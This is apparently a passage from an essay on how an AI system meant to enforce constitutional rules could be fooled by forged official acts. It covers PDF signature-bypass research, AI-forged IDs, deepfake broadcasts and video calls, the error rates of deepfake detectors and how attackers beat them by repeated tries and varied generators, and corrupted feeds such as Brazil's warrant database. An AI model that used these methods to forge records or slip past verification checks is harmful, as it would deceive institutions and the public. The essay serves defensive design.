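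A second check helps. Kodex, a company that screens police requests for technology firms, told Krebs that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it processed in a year, or about 30%, failed a second stage of verification. Some of those may have come from real officers who could not be reached in time, so 30% is not necessarily the fraud rate. But the share is high enough to show that an address on a police domain is weak evidence by itself.

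Criminals then targeted the screening company's own accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* describes screenshots from a compromised Kodex account. *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access* (Miller-Osborn, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a seller on a criminal forum offered American police email accounts for $1,000 each, access to Kodex for $2,000 and forged police identification for another $500. The seller may have been lying about the goods, but the prices are trivial compared with what a president seeking a third term might pay.

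Miller-Osborn recommends calling the police department on its publicly listed number. An enforcer should also check by phone, using contact details it chooses itself and never those in the message it is checking. A call exposes an outsider who has stolen a password, but not a corrupt official who answers the phone.

Kodex also gives officials with a long history of valid requests a better rating. Patient criminals can exploit this trust. Kodex's founder, Matt Donahue, describes how an impostor might first ask a company to freeze an account, which seems harmless, and return weeks later to ask for the money. An attacker with access to a gazette office's account could likewise send an enforcer months of accurate notices about fishing quotas before sending a false one about term limits. A good record on minor notices should therefore count for little when a new notice has much higher stakes.

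A sender can use a claimed emergency as part of the deception. If the sender persuades an enforcer that a false rejection would be as disastrous as a false acceptance, say because the country would have no lawful president by Friday, the enforcer's threshold for acceptance falls (from 90% to 50% in the earlier example) even though the sender has supplied no evidence of a vote. Designers can prevent this by fixing the ratio of the two harms in advance for each kind of act, but the enforcer will then respond badly to some real emergencies.

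### Papers made with AI

AI has made convincing fake documents cheap and quick to produce. In early 2024 a 404 Media reporter passed the identity check of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX with a fake ID from OnlyFake, a website that charged $15 for one. In April 2025 the Polish investor Borys Musielak used ChatGPT to copy his own passport in about five minutes and predicted that the image would get past many automated checks. AppZen, which makes software for auditing expenses, told the Financial Times that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, up from none a year earlier. That figure excludes fakes that nobody noticed.

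The best public evidence on detection comes from FantasyID, a set of test documents published in 2025 by researchers at Idiap, a Swiss institute. They designed identity cards for invented holders, using the faces of real people, then printed the cards and photographed them with three devices. They made forgeries by altering the images with generative AI tools. They tested several leading forgery detectors, each set to raise false alarms on about 10% of genuine cards. The detectors missed close to half of the forgeries.

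With those error rates, a genuine card passes 90% of the time and a forged one about 50% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that a card is genuine by only 1.8. An enforcer that began at 50% confidence would end at about 64%, far short of 90%. Detectors have probably improved since then, but so have image generators. Gazettes may also be harder to judge than identity cards, because a photograph of a card contains traces of the camera and paper that a forger may disturb, while a gazette created as a digital file has none.

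Border officials rely much less on the look of a passport because they can read a chip inside it whose contents the issuing state has digitally signed. Musielak's image had no chip. An enforcer should prefer a check that a better image generator cannot defeat, such as verifying a digital signature or searching an official register.

### Signed PDFs that displayed the wrong text

A signature check can fail because of flaws in the software that performs it. Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues (2019), in *1 Trillion Dollar Refund*, tested 22 programs for viewing PDFs by taking a validly signed file and changing what a reader would see. They counted an attack as successful only if the program displayed the new text and still reported that the signature was valid and the document unaltered. At least one attack succeeded against 21 of the 22 programs, including the then-current version of Adobe's reader.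 The exception was a 2013 Adobe program for Linux. The title refers to an Amazon invoice that the researchers altered to show a refund of a trillion dollars.

The attacks also succeeded against six of the eight online signature-checking services tested. One of the other two could not be evaluated because it rejected even valid documents, so only one service withstood the attacks.

The researchers did not steal a key or break the cryptography in any of these attacks. The signature still matched the original contents, but the program displayed something else from the same file. Mladenov and colleagues found two main causes. The PDF standard did not explain how to verify a signature, so each developer had invented a method. The programs were also built to open damaged files whenever possible. An attacker needed only one document with a real signature, and a gazette office that signs its notices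 publishes new ones all the time. In Austria, a new law takes effect through publication in a signed PDF, and one of the services that failed the test was Austrian.

An AI enforcer might be especially vulnerable to this sort of mistake. It would probably use one program to check the signature and another to extract the text for a language model. If the two programs processed different parts of the file, the first would verify one text while the model read another, and no human would be looking at the page.

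The researchers reported the flaws to the affected companies and helped to fix them. Corrected software was available by March 2019, according to Hackaday's *1 trillion USD refund PDF enclosed* (2019). But the same group soon found deeper problems. The PDF standard permits some changes after signing, such as comments and completed forms. Mainka, Mladenov and colleagues reported in *Attacks bypassing the signature validation in PDF* (2020) that attackers could use this flexibility to replace a document's contents without affecting the status of its signature. Sixteen of the 29 viewers in the full study were vulnerable. The forger had to prepare the file before the official signed it, which an outsider could rarely do but a clerk who drafts gazette notices could do easily.

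*Breaking the Specification* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2021) then examined certification signatures, a second type that lets the signer permit certain changes. Only two of the 26 applications tested resisted every attack. Adobe and some other makers released fixes for these problems too. Anyone who builds an enforcer can install the fixes, but the format is so complicated that it would be rash to assume no one will find a fourth set of flaws.

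In 2019, Mladenov and colleagues proposed rejecting any file whose signature doesn't cover all of it except the space for the signature itself. This rule would stop many forgeries, but it would also reject some genuine documents. If the speaker signed an amendment and the president then signed the same PDF, the president's signature would add material that the speaker's did not cover, so a program that applied the rule to each signature would reject the document. A simpler solution is for the gazette office to sign a plain text file, and for the enforcer to read exactly the bytes whose signature it has checked.

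### Valid certificates for Mickey Mouse

In 2021, European Union countries began issuing digital Covid certificates, each with a QR code containing a person's name, vaccination details and a signature from a national authority. An app could check the signature without contacting the authority. That October, certificates for Adolf Hitler, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob SquarePants circulated online, and official apps accepted some of them as valid.

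Many people assumed that someone had stolen a signing key, which would have let the thief produce unlimited certificates. The European Commission said that the keys were safe and that somebody with valid access to a national health system, or somebody misusing that person's access, had most likely entered names such as Mickey Mouse and let the system sign the certificates. The apps had therefore worked as designed. They could verify that an official system had signed a code, but not that the person named in it had been vaccinated.

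The false Covid certificates needed a different remedy from the documents in the PDF study. In that study, an honest office had signed a true document and faulty software displayed a false one, so better software was enough. The false certificates were already false when they were signed, so no improvement to the apps' signature check would have helped. The remedy had to come before signing, in the rules about who could enter data and what evidence they needed.

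Withdrawing a compromised key would also have invalidated every certificate it had signed for a real vaccination, so authorities blocked the individual false certificates instead. They could do this because the names were absurd and the pranksters had posted the codes in public. A false certificate with an ordinary name, shown only at restaurants, would have attracted no attention. A false amendment would be similarly hard to notice, because a forger who wanted an enforcer to believe it would choose a plausible vote count, such as 214.

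### How long a signature lasts

Even an honest signature on a true document loses its value if someone breaks the mathematics behind it, because forgers can then compute private keys from public ones and sign whatever they like. AI has made this danger more pressing. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic found the attack with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone can verify it by running the code, which recovers private keys and signs chosen messages. No system in everyday use was affected.

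On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI made a more serious announcement. They said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and patching the same method would not remove them. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

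The companies did not name any algorithm or say whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both, how much computing an attack would need, or whether anyone had used one to forge a signature. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The US government had been similarly guarded three days earlier, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other offices said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Even so, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards.

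An enforcer's designers should plan for the day when people can forge a gazette's signature, even though these weaknesses do not show that anyone can do so now. They should not expect much warning. The two companies knew of the weaknesses before the public did, and they point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. A government that made such a discovery might prefer to use it in secret.

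Old signatures are a harder problem than new ones. Suppose someone breaks the gazette office's signature scheme in 2035. The office can switch to a new scheme for later notices, but a forger can still produce an amendment dated 2026 with a signature that looks right for that year. Revoking the old key does not solve this, because the enforcer must either reject every genuine law from before 2035 or keep trusting documents with an early enough date, which the forger can write on the file.

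The usual solution is to renew the evidence while the old signature scheme is still secure. An archive computes a hash of every existing gazette and has an independent service sign and date the list under a newer scheme. A forged gazette dated 2026 that surfaces after 2035 will then be missing from the list. The method depends on the hash function remaining secure, so it is sensible to also keep complete copies in several places, including on paper. It also depends on starting before the old scheme is broken, and the December statement is a good reason to start now.

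Renewal is routine for an archive meant to last a century, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider institutions that would last for millions of years. If each signature scheme stayed secure for 50 years, roughly the age of the widely used RSA scheme, invented in 1977, an enforcer would have to renew its archive 20,000 times in a million years. Each time, whoever compiled the new list would have a chance to add a law that no parliament had passed.

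## Fabricated speeches, broadcasts and legislative sessions

People learn much of what they know about official acts from unsigned sources. They watch a president resign on television, hear the speaker of parliament read out a result, or get a minister's confirmation by phone. An enforcer that ignored recordings and calls would have less evidence to check a signed notice from a corrupt gazette office against. If it considers them, it has to account for the possibility that they are fake.

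A legislative session is much harder to fake than a speech. A leader's faked announcement needs one convincing face and voice for about a minute, and some way to reach people who will believe it. In a live call, the fake official must also respond to the other person. A faked parliamentary session would need to show a chamber full of well-known people who stay recognizable for hours, follow the rules of procedure and vote in numbers that match the written records. Forgers have faked announcements many times and have staged calls that passed for live ones. There appear to be no reports in English of a faked vote or a complete faked session.

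### Announcements by leaders

On June 5, 2023, hackers took over television and radio stations in Russian regions near Ukraine and broadcast a fake address in which President Vladimir Putin seemed to declare martial law. The fake Putin said that Ukrainian troops had invaded the Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk regions and announced a general evacuation of all three, according to DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023). He also warned that he would order a general mobilization, as Semafor's *Putin deep fake broadcast in parts of Russia declares martial law* reports. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed the hack the same day. Radio Mir, one of the stations, said it had lasted around 40 minutes.

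A declaration of martial law is an official act, and this fake one went out on real stations, so an enforcer that relied on those stations would have received a false message through the right channel. The deception ended quickly because the Russian government had good reason to deny it, but a president who wants a third term has no such reason to deny a fake video of parliament granting one. An enforcer should therefore give little weight to the lack of a denial from anyone who benefits from an announcement.

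Hackers had used a similar method in March 2022, when they placed a minute-long fake video of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling soldiers to lay down their arms on a Ukrainian news website, according to Michigan Public (2022). *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton et al., 2026) mentions a more recent fake that announced the resignation of Moldova's president, and others in which a candidate in Ireland withdrew from an election.

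In December 2025, a video imitating a news broadcast falsely reported that a military officer had seized power in France, and it spread without a hacked channel. It was played twelve million times on Facebook, according to heise online's *Fake news about coup*, and a worried African head of state messaged President Emmanuel Macron to ask what was going on. Facebook refused to block the video because it did not violate the company's terms. Le Monde traced it to a 17-year-old from Burkina Faso who wanted to advertise training in making AI videos. He took it down shortly after the newspaper called.

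A teenager with no political aim misled a head of state who presumably had an embassy to ask. He sensibly contacted Macron, the person most likely to know, but did so by direct message on Facebook. If there had been a coup, the plotters might have been running Macron's account and could have replied that all was well.

Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels have also faked statements by ordinary members of parliament. In August 2026, gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, had found deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender and peace talks. The clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks. A single member's statement does not change the law, but an enforcer unsure about a vote might reasonably check whether members later spoke of it as real, and forgers could easily supply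 such statements.

The danger from political deepfakes has arguably been exaggerated. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) points out that there is no documented case of a deepfake video deciding any of the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain and the European Union. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of the fakes without detection software. Raza concludes that researchers have focused on the wrong threat and should work more on sexual images made without consent and on fraud with cloned voices.

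Raza's evidence is more reassuring about voters than about an enforcer. The public had time to examine those videos, but a machine that acted within minutes of receiving one would not. A compulsory delay of, say, two weeks before an amendment took effect would provide that time, as long as people were free to object. Raza's closest thing to a counterexample is an audio recording released in Slovakia in September 2023, during the media silence before an election, and a government that can close newspapers can impose a similar silence.

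### Calls with officials

An enforcer could call the speaker of parliament to ask whether a vote took place, but it would need to know that the person answering was really the speaker. A fraud in Singapore in 2026 shows how convincing a false call can be. It began, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), when a man received a WhatsApp message with the profile photo of the secretary to the cabinet, inviting him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email from a Proton Mail address then asked for urgent funding connected with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. An enclosed letter of guarantee with Wong's signature promised that the government would repay him within 15 business days. The man also signed a confidentiality agreement.

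According to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the Zoom meeting seemed to include Singapore's president, Prime Minister Wong, another minister, central bank staff, the Canadian foreign minister and people from the investment company BlackRock. The fake officials gave a briefing, and the fake Wong acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks. A supposed lawyer then persuaded the victim to transfer at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million, according to Beltran's *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*, 2026). The victim discovered the fraud when he contacted the real secretary to the cabinet.

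The police found that the speech did not match the speakers' lips and that all of it came from a single account. Both facts suggest that the forgers had prepared everything in advance, in which case the false prime minister could not have answered a question. The forgers avoided that problem by making the victim a member of the audience. They knew whom they had invited, so they could also prepare a personal line for the closing remarks, which made the performance seem live.

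An enforcer can defend itself against a prepared video by asking the speaker to do something the forgers could not have expected, such as reading out a random number and then naming the members who were absent that day. This would not stop a forger who alters their own face and voice during the call, and there is little good evidence on how often software can detect this. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 and found none that mainly addressed live impersonation, though the search had limited coverage of computer security conferences. None of 13 widely cited test collections included live material either. Yet in 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup authorized a transfer of $25 million after a video call in which, according to Raza, every other participant was synthetic.

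The confidentiality agreement was probably as useful to the Singapore forgers as the video, since it gave the businessman they targeted a reason not to ask anyone else. An AI system has an advantage over him here because its designers can make it check with other people every time, however secret or important the caller says the matter is.

### Sessions and votes

The fake parliamentary scenes that fact-checkers have described are short and mostly sensational. VERA Files' *Video of explosion during Senate session AI-GENERATED* (2025) examined a 16-second clip of a blast in the Philippine Senate. Fact Crescendo's *No, Bolivia’s Parliament Did Not Collapse During a Session* covers a falling wall, and NewsMeter's *Donkey enters Pakistan Parliament?* covers a donkey walking down the aisle of the National Assembly. None of these fakes shows members passing a law.

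Consistency is now a bigger obstacle to a longer fake than cost. In August 2026, gen-ai.news reported that Alibaba's Wan3.0 model could generate clips of up to 30 seconds, at $6 for a 30-second clip in high definition. A three-hour session would take 360 such clips, or about $2,160 if every one came out right the first time. But the forger would have to keep the faces, clothes and seats of, say, 300 members the same through all 360 clips. A member who was in the hospital that day could also expose the fake if it showed them voting.

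Changing a few seconds of a real session would be much easier. In December 2025 a video circulated in which the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appeared to tell parliament that Pakistan's elections were more credible than India's. He had spoken about alleged vote theft, but someone had used AI to add the remark about Pakistan, according to *Rahul Gandhi says elections in Pakistan are more credible than in India?* (Sharon, 2025). A forger could similarly alter the recording of a failed vote by changing only the speaker's announcement of the result, from 190 in favor to 214. Everything else would be genuine, including the faces, the seats and the absence of the member in the hospital.

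The official transcript would usually expose such a change. AAP's *Aussies targeted by fake reports of political squabbles* used Hansard, the transcript of Australia's parliament, to disprove a written account of a shouting match between Senator Fatima Payman and Angus Taylor, the opposition leader. Payman and Taylor also sit in different houses. But an enforcer may want the video because it doubts the transcript, as it might have in Zimbabwe in 2017, when parliament disowned its own record of a vote. If the video and transcript conflict, the enforcer needs a way to judge the video without relying on the transcript.

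### How detectors work

A deepfake detector is usually a neural network that converts a video into a score. Developers train it on videos labeled as real or fake, and it learns statistical differences between the two groups. Some detectors analyze single frames, some measure how the picture changes from one frame to the next, and others use the motion data that video files store to save space. Many older detectors learned the traces that face-swapping leaves around a face. Those traces help little against current generators, which create the entire scene.

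The operator chooses a threshold and treats every video that scores above it as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine videos. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine video. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

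Deepfake detectors have long done better in the laboratory than outside it. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that one detector had an AUC of around 0.99 on controlled collections but about 0.8 on WildDeepfake. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of deepfakes shared on social media, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (2026) adds that these results were markedly worse than the vendors' marketing claims. One likely reason detectors do worse outside the laboratory is what *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) calls shortcut learning. If all the fakes in a collection have been compressed twice and the real videos once, a detector can score well just by measuring compression.

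### Results on the newest fakes

In *DF26*, a study from the autumn of 2026, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues collected 271 real clips of one person speaking in public, including official statements, and used seven recent generators to produce 2,420 fakes that resembled them. They tested nine detectors trained on face manipulations from 2019. On an existing collection of celebrity deepfakes, the detectors had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94. On the new clips, the best reached 0.70 and several did no better than chance.

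People also did badly. Shykula and colleagues showed clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, who recognized 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. A viewer's verdict of "real" therefore multiplies the odds that a clip is genuine by only 1.6. The volunteers saw five-second clips without sound and did not know the speakers, so a colleague of the person on screen would probably do better. But the volunteers could not distinguish one generator's clips from real footage, calling 25% of them fake compared with 24% of the real clips.

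The detectors failed partly because their training data was old. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on official-statement fakes from a single recent generator, its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on fakes from three of the four commercial generators, none of which it had seen. On the fourth, Kling 3.0, it stayed at 0.70. Retraining on a different generator's fakes lowered the average AUC. An enforcer would so need to retrain its detector regularly, and could not be sure which new generators each update would cover.

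Cakiroglu and colleagues tested detectors on 10,800 fake clips of invented politicians in speeches, briefings, legislatures and other political scenes, and on 2,632 real clips from sources such as the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin. Six published detectors had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.78. The threshold chosen in training was meant to flag 5% of real videos as fake, but the published detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real political clips. An enforcer using such a detector would wrongly reject many genuine recordings even without an attack.

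Their own detector, Tau-Anchor, did much better, with an AUC of 0.94. When they set its threshold to flag 5% of the real political clips, it caught 78% of the fakes, while no previously published detector caught more than 39%. An enforcer could set a threshold in the same way, because parliaments have archives of genuine footage. But Tau-Anchor's AUC fell to 0.72 on official statements from another collection, DF26. Cakiroglu and colleagues also found that changes too small to notice could get nearly all fakes past most of the existing detectors, though Tau-Anchor resisted them far better.

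Both studies used clips of five seconds or less, but a parliamentary session lasts for hours. For many detectors, Shykula and colleagues averaged the scores of 32 evenly spaced frames. In a three-hour recording, that would mean one frame about every five and a half minutes, with only about a 3% chance that any of them fell within a particular ten-second passage. The enforcer could instead check the recording in 2,160 five-second pieces, but a detector that raised false alarms on 5% of genuine pieces would flag about 108 in an unaltered session. The designers would need a detector with far fewer false alarms, or a rule to examine only the announcement of the result, where a forger would be most likely to change something.

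### What a 5% error rate would mean

Suppose detectors improve until they misclassify only 5% of genuine recordings and 5% of fakes. An enforcer would still have a serious problem if most of the recordings it received were fake. If people submit 1,000 recordings, of which 10 are genuine, the detector passes an average of 9.5 genuine recordings (95% of 10) and 49.5 fakes (5% of 990). Only about 16% of the 59 recordings that pass are genuine.

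The calculation assumes the enforcer knows nothing else about the recordings and the 5% applies to the fakes attackers actually send, which may be harder to detect than those in a test. The figure of 10 in 1,000 is invented, but a low share is plausible because real amendments are rare. If Tau-Anchor's results on political clips are used instead of the 5%, the detector would pass about 219 of the 990 fakes, and only about 4% of the recordings it passed would be genuine.

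A single attacker can also keep trying, as in the earlier example of 100 forgeries. If each fake has an independent 5% chance of passing and only one needs to pass, an attacker with 50 fakes has about a 92% chance of success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

Defenders can fairly reply that no sensible institution would allow 50 attempts against a single check. If a second check also passes 5% of fakes, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, only 0.25% of fakes pass both. The table gives the chance that at least one fake succeeds.

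| Fakes submitted | One check | Two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 92% | 12% |

Of the 1,000 recordings, about 9 genuine ones and 2.5 fakes would pass both checks, so the second check would also raise the genuine share of the recordings that pass from 16% to about 78%. But the enforcer would reject almost 10% of genuine recordings instead of 5%.

These improvements depend on conditions that are hard to guarantee. Two detectors trained on the same old videos tend to miss the same fakes, so a second one may add little. A call to the speaker's office is a better second check, because making a more convincing video does not give a forger control of the office's phone line. Limiting attempts is also difficult. A limit per sender fails if the attacker can pose as many senders, and a limit of three recordings per vote would let an attacker use up all three before the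 genuine recording arrived.

Attackers who have a copy of the detector can also practice in private, where no limit applies. Even without a copy, they can learn from its answers. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), warns of this danger for tools that read watermarks, the hidden signals that mark AI-made files, and recommends extra safeguards before a company opens such a tool to the public. An enforcer could similarly keep its detector and scores secret, but citizens would then find it harder to check why it had rejected a recording of their parliament's vote.

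Repeated attempts are also not independent, because a detector's mistakes cluster by generator. One detector in the DF26 study had an AUC of 0.93 on fakes that one generator made from text and only 0.57 on those from another. A detector that caught every fake from 19 generators and none from a twentieth would miss 5% of fakes on average. An attacker who sent 50 fakes from one randomly chosen generator would succeed only 5% of the time, but one who sent a single fake from each of the 20 would be certain to succeed. The figure of 92% therefore overstates the chance of success for an attacker who keeps using one generator and understates it for one who tries many.

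Restricting where recordings can come from may be the most effective change. If the enforcer accepts them only from parliament's own archive, and this keeps out all but 10 of the 990 fakes, the same detector with a 5% error rate will pass an average of 9.5 genuine recordings and 0.5 fakes. The genuine share of what passes rises from 16% to 95%. This holds only as long as attackers cannot put their own files into the archive.

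## Corrupted official data feeds

An attacker might also corrupt trusted sources other than Parliament's archive, such as a court's docket. Google can expose a forged judgment by looking it up in the docket, but if the forger has entered the judgment there, the lookup will make the forgery appear genuine.

If an intruder enters a false notice into the gazette office's own publishing system, the system will sign, number and publish it like any other. Every check of the notice's origin will succeed, as with the Covid certificate for Mickey Mouse, because the notice did come from the gazette office. A verifier can detect that it is false only from its content or by comparing it with another source.

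An outsider who breaks into a gazette office's systems and an employee who abuses legitimate access can plant the same false entry, but the employee can be harder to stop. After a break-in, everyone at the office wants the truth to come out, and closing the stolen account may be enough to shut the attacker out. A corrupt employee still has a working password after planting the entry and knows when colleagues check the work.

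### A judge's warrant for his own arrest

Brazil keeps its arrest warrants and release orders in a national database run by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts. On January 4, 2023, a warrant for the arrest of Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes appeared in the database. Moraes had supposedly issued it himself, and it carried his signature, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). ABCD Jornal's *Retirado do ar, sistema que monitora prisões será restabelecido nesta quinta-feira* quotes the text, in which Moraes orders his own arrest for abusing the courts, compares himself to a god of Olympus and ends with a campaign slogan of the new president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

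Ten orders to release prisoners followed. The Brazilian Report gives the number as 11, perhaps because the police counted 11 false documents, including the warrant.

The most detailed account of the intrusion is Moraes's Supreme Court decision in *Petição 11.626 Distrito Federal*, which quotes the police and a technical report by the council. The hacker Walter Delgatti Neto had entered the council's network with the credentials of people who worked there. On the day of the attack, someone used one of those accounts to create a new one with a judge's privileges. The false entries came from the new account, so the system treated them as a judge's.

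Delgatti confessed to the intrusion and the warrant. He said he had acted for Carla Zambelli, a member of Congress and supporter of former president Jair Bolsonaro. He also said that she had drafted the warrant and that he had to improve its Portuguese. He denied planting the release orders and blamed another man, with whom he had shared a password.

The council discovered the warrant the same day. By Delgatti's account, Zambelli had leaked the draft to a news site, and a judge ordering his own arrest would have attracted attention anyway. The council blocked the credential, took the database offline and expected to restore it by 1 p.m. the next day. Its technicians restored a backup from January 3 and compared its list of users with the current one to find out what the intruder had done.

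Removing the intruder took much longer. When police questioned Delgatti on June 27, almost six months later, he said he had first broken in around September 2022 and could still enter some of the council's systems. If so, he could have spent months planting believable false entries.

The release orders are a better model than the warrant for a serious attack on an enforcer, because they contained nothing absurd. CNJ's *Portaria Presidência N. 3, de 06 de janeiro de 2023* (2023), which opened an internal inquiry, mentions that the same justice was both the issuer and the target of the warrant. A rule against that combination would have blocked the warrant but none of the release orders. No prison carried out the release orders. The police say only that this was for reasons beyond the intruder's control.

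The attack's timing may have helped, because it came eight weeks before prisons were due to stop checking release orders against other court systems. Prison officials had been under instructions to search every available database before releasing anyone, and public defenders in the state of Ceará complained that the searches kept prisoners waiting longer than the permitted 24 hours. In November 2022 the CNJ (2022) therefore required prisons to obey a release order from the national database within 24 hours, without checking any other court system. That part of the rule took effect on March 1, 2023. The council had a good reason for the change, since every day of checking keeps somebody in prison who should be free, but it also removed the check most likely to expose a false order from the database itself.

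In May 2025 a five-judge panel of the Supreme Court, including Moraes, unanimously sentenced Zambelli to 10 years in prison and Delgatti to 8 years and 3 months. It also ordered them to pay two million reais (about $357,000) in damages, according to MercoPress' *Brazil* (2025). Justice Cármen Lúcia, in *Ação Penal 2.428 Distrito Federal*, found the crimes of breaking into a computer system and *falsidade ideológica* firmly proved. The second is the offense of putting a false statement into a document, which Brazilian law distinguishes from forging the document. It fits an entry that was false from the start but was issued by the real database.

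Zambelli fled to the United States and then to Italy, where she is a citizen, and the Italian police arrested her. Her conviction is now final in Brazil, but in May 2026 Italy's highest court refused to extradite her and she went free. Correio do Brasil's *Itália nega extradição de Carla Zambelli citando Moraes* (2026) reports that the court refused because Moraes had been both the victim and a judge in the case. His dual role is a fair reason to be cautious about his account of the facts, although the technical evidence came from the council and Delgatti confessed. Brazil has also requested her extradition over a separate conviction, for chasing a man at gunpoint. In November 2026 a court in Rome postponed its review of that request until February 2027, according to Imirante's *Justiça italiana adia para fevereiro reavaliação de pedido de extradição* (2026).

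Meanwhile, attackers had returned to the database, where false warrants for Moraes and President Lula appeared on January 20, 2026 (Mac Cord, 2026, *Polícia mira hacker do DF em fraude no TJ-GO*). The police said a 15-year-old had confessed and the attackers had used passwords stolen from court staff. Somebody had used just one of the stolen credentials to add, change or delete warrants 102 times. The police believe sellers were offering such access so that gang members could have their own warrants removed. According to the authorities, security systems caught the frauds in time and no criminal benefited.

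Deleting records may be more dangerous than inserting false ones, such as the warrants for Lula and Moraes that made the news. Someone may notice odd names or wording in a false warrant, but a police officer who searches for a deleted warrant gets the same result as for someone who was never wanted. Similarly, an attacker who wanted an enforcer to accept an invalid amendment might only need to delete the court ruling that struck it down.

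### Two dispatches from Warsaw

At 2:00 p.m. on Friday, May 31, 2024, the state-owned Polish Press Agency (PAP) carried a report that "partial military mobilisation will be announced in Poland" on July 1. The report added that the government would call up 200,000 people, including ordinary civilians, and send them to Ukraine. The agency quickly withdrew the report, but had to withdraw it again after it reappeared at 2:20.

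PAP said its staff had neither written nor sent the reports. The prime minister's chief of staff denied the story within 15 minutes of its appearing, according to Notes from Poland (2024). Prime Minister Donald Tusk and the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, soon blamed Russia, a week before elections to the European Parliament. Investigators had hardly begun work by then, though the two men may well have been right. The agency's deputy editor said it had identified and secured the route the reports had taken.

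Nobody seems to have acted on the false mobilization report except to deny it. Gawkowski thanked Polish journalists for quickly recognizing it as disinformation. The story had some plausibility because the foreign minister had said that week that Poland should not rule out sending troops to Ukraine. But it would have been extraordinary for the government to reveal in a news agency report that it was ordering 200,000 people there, many of them civilians.

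A denial within 15 minutes is about as fast as any government could manage, but an enforcer that acted within seconds would already have responded to the report. If it always accepted the latest message, it would have accepted the mobilization report at 2:00, rejected it when the agency withdrew it, and accepted it again when the report was repeated at 2:20, five minutes after the government's denial. Once an institution has disowned something its feed carried, an enforcer should treat the feed as compromised until the institution has confirmed by another route that it has regained control of the feed.

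The report was also not an official act. Under Poland's constitution, the president orders a mobilization at the prime minister's request, and a news agency can only report that this has happened or soon will. An enforcer that required the president's order would have ignored both dispatches. The same rule would not have helped in Brazil, where the attackers planted their entries in the database that prisons had to follow.

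### A bet settled by a map

The third case involves a private feed. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organization in Washington, publishes an online map of the front lines in Ukraine. Polymarket, a website where people bet on world events, uses the map to settle bets on the war. One bet was on whether Russia would capture a particular intersection in the eastern town of Myrnohrad by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on November 15, 2025.

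The full rule appears on Struct, a website that displays Polymarket trades. Russia would count as having captured the intersection "if any part of the intersection is shaded red on the ISW map" by the deadline. A rival map, DeepStateMap, could be used if the ISW map was "rendered unavailable", but the rule provided no backup if the map was available but wrong. Another clause excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map" without specifying who would decide that the map contained an error, or whether a deliberate edit counted as one.

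Another clause made the bet easier to manipulate. Once Russia had captured the intersection, losing it again would not change the result, so a patch of red that appeared on the map for only a day could be enough. A day could also be enough if a system falsely accepts an amendment that abolishes a term limit and the president can use that day to register for the next election.

Shortly before the bet was settled, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance over the intersection, although Russia had not taken the town. Polymarket paid the people who had bet on its capture, and the false advance was gone by the next morning, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Some winners made profits of up to 33,000%, having paid about a third of a cent for each dollar they received. Other traders had evidently considered a capture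 almost impossible, and they lost their money even though they were right. Responsible Statecraft gives the total wagered as $1.3 million, while Struct shows a volume of $289,000 for this bet. The larger figure may include bets on Myrnohrad with other deadlines.

On November 17 ISW (2025) apologized for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit." The next day it removed a researcher's name from its website and from the credits of its daily maps. One unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW did not confirm this or say who had made the edit. No public evidence shows that the person who made it had placed a bet. If the source is right, an insider made the edit and did not need a stolen password.

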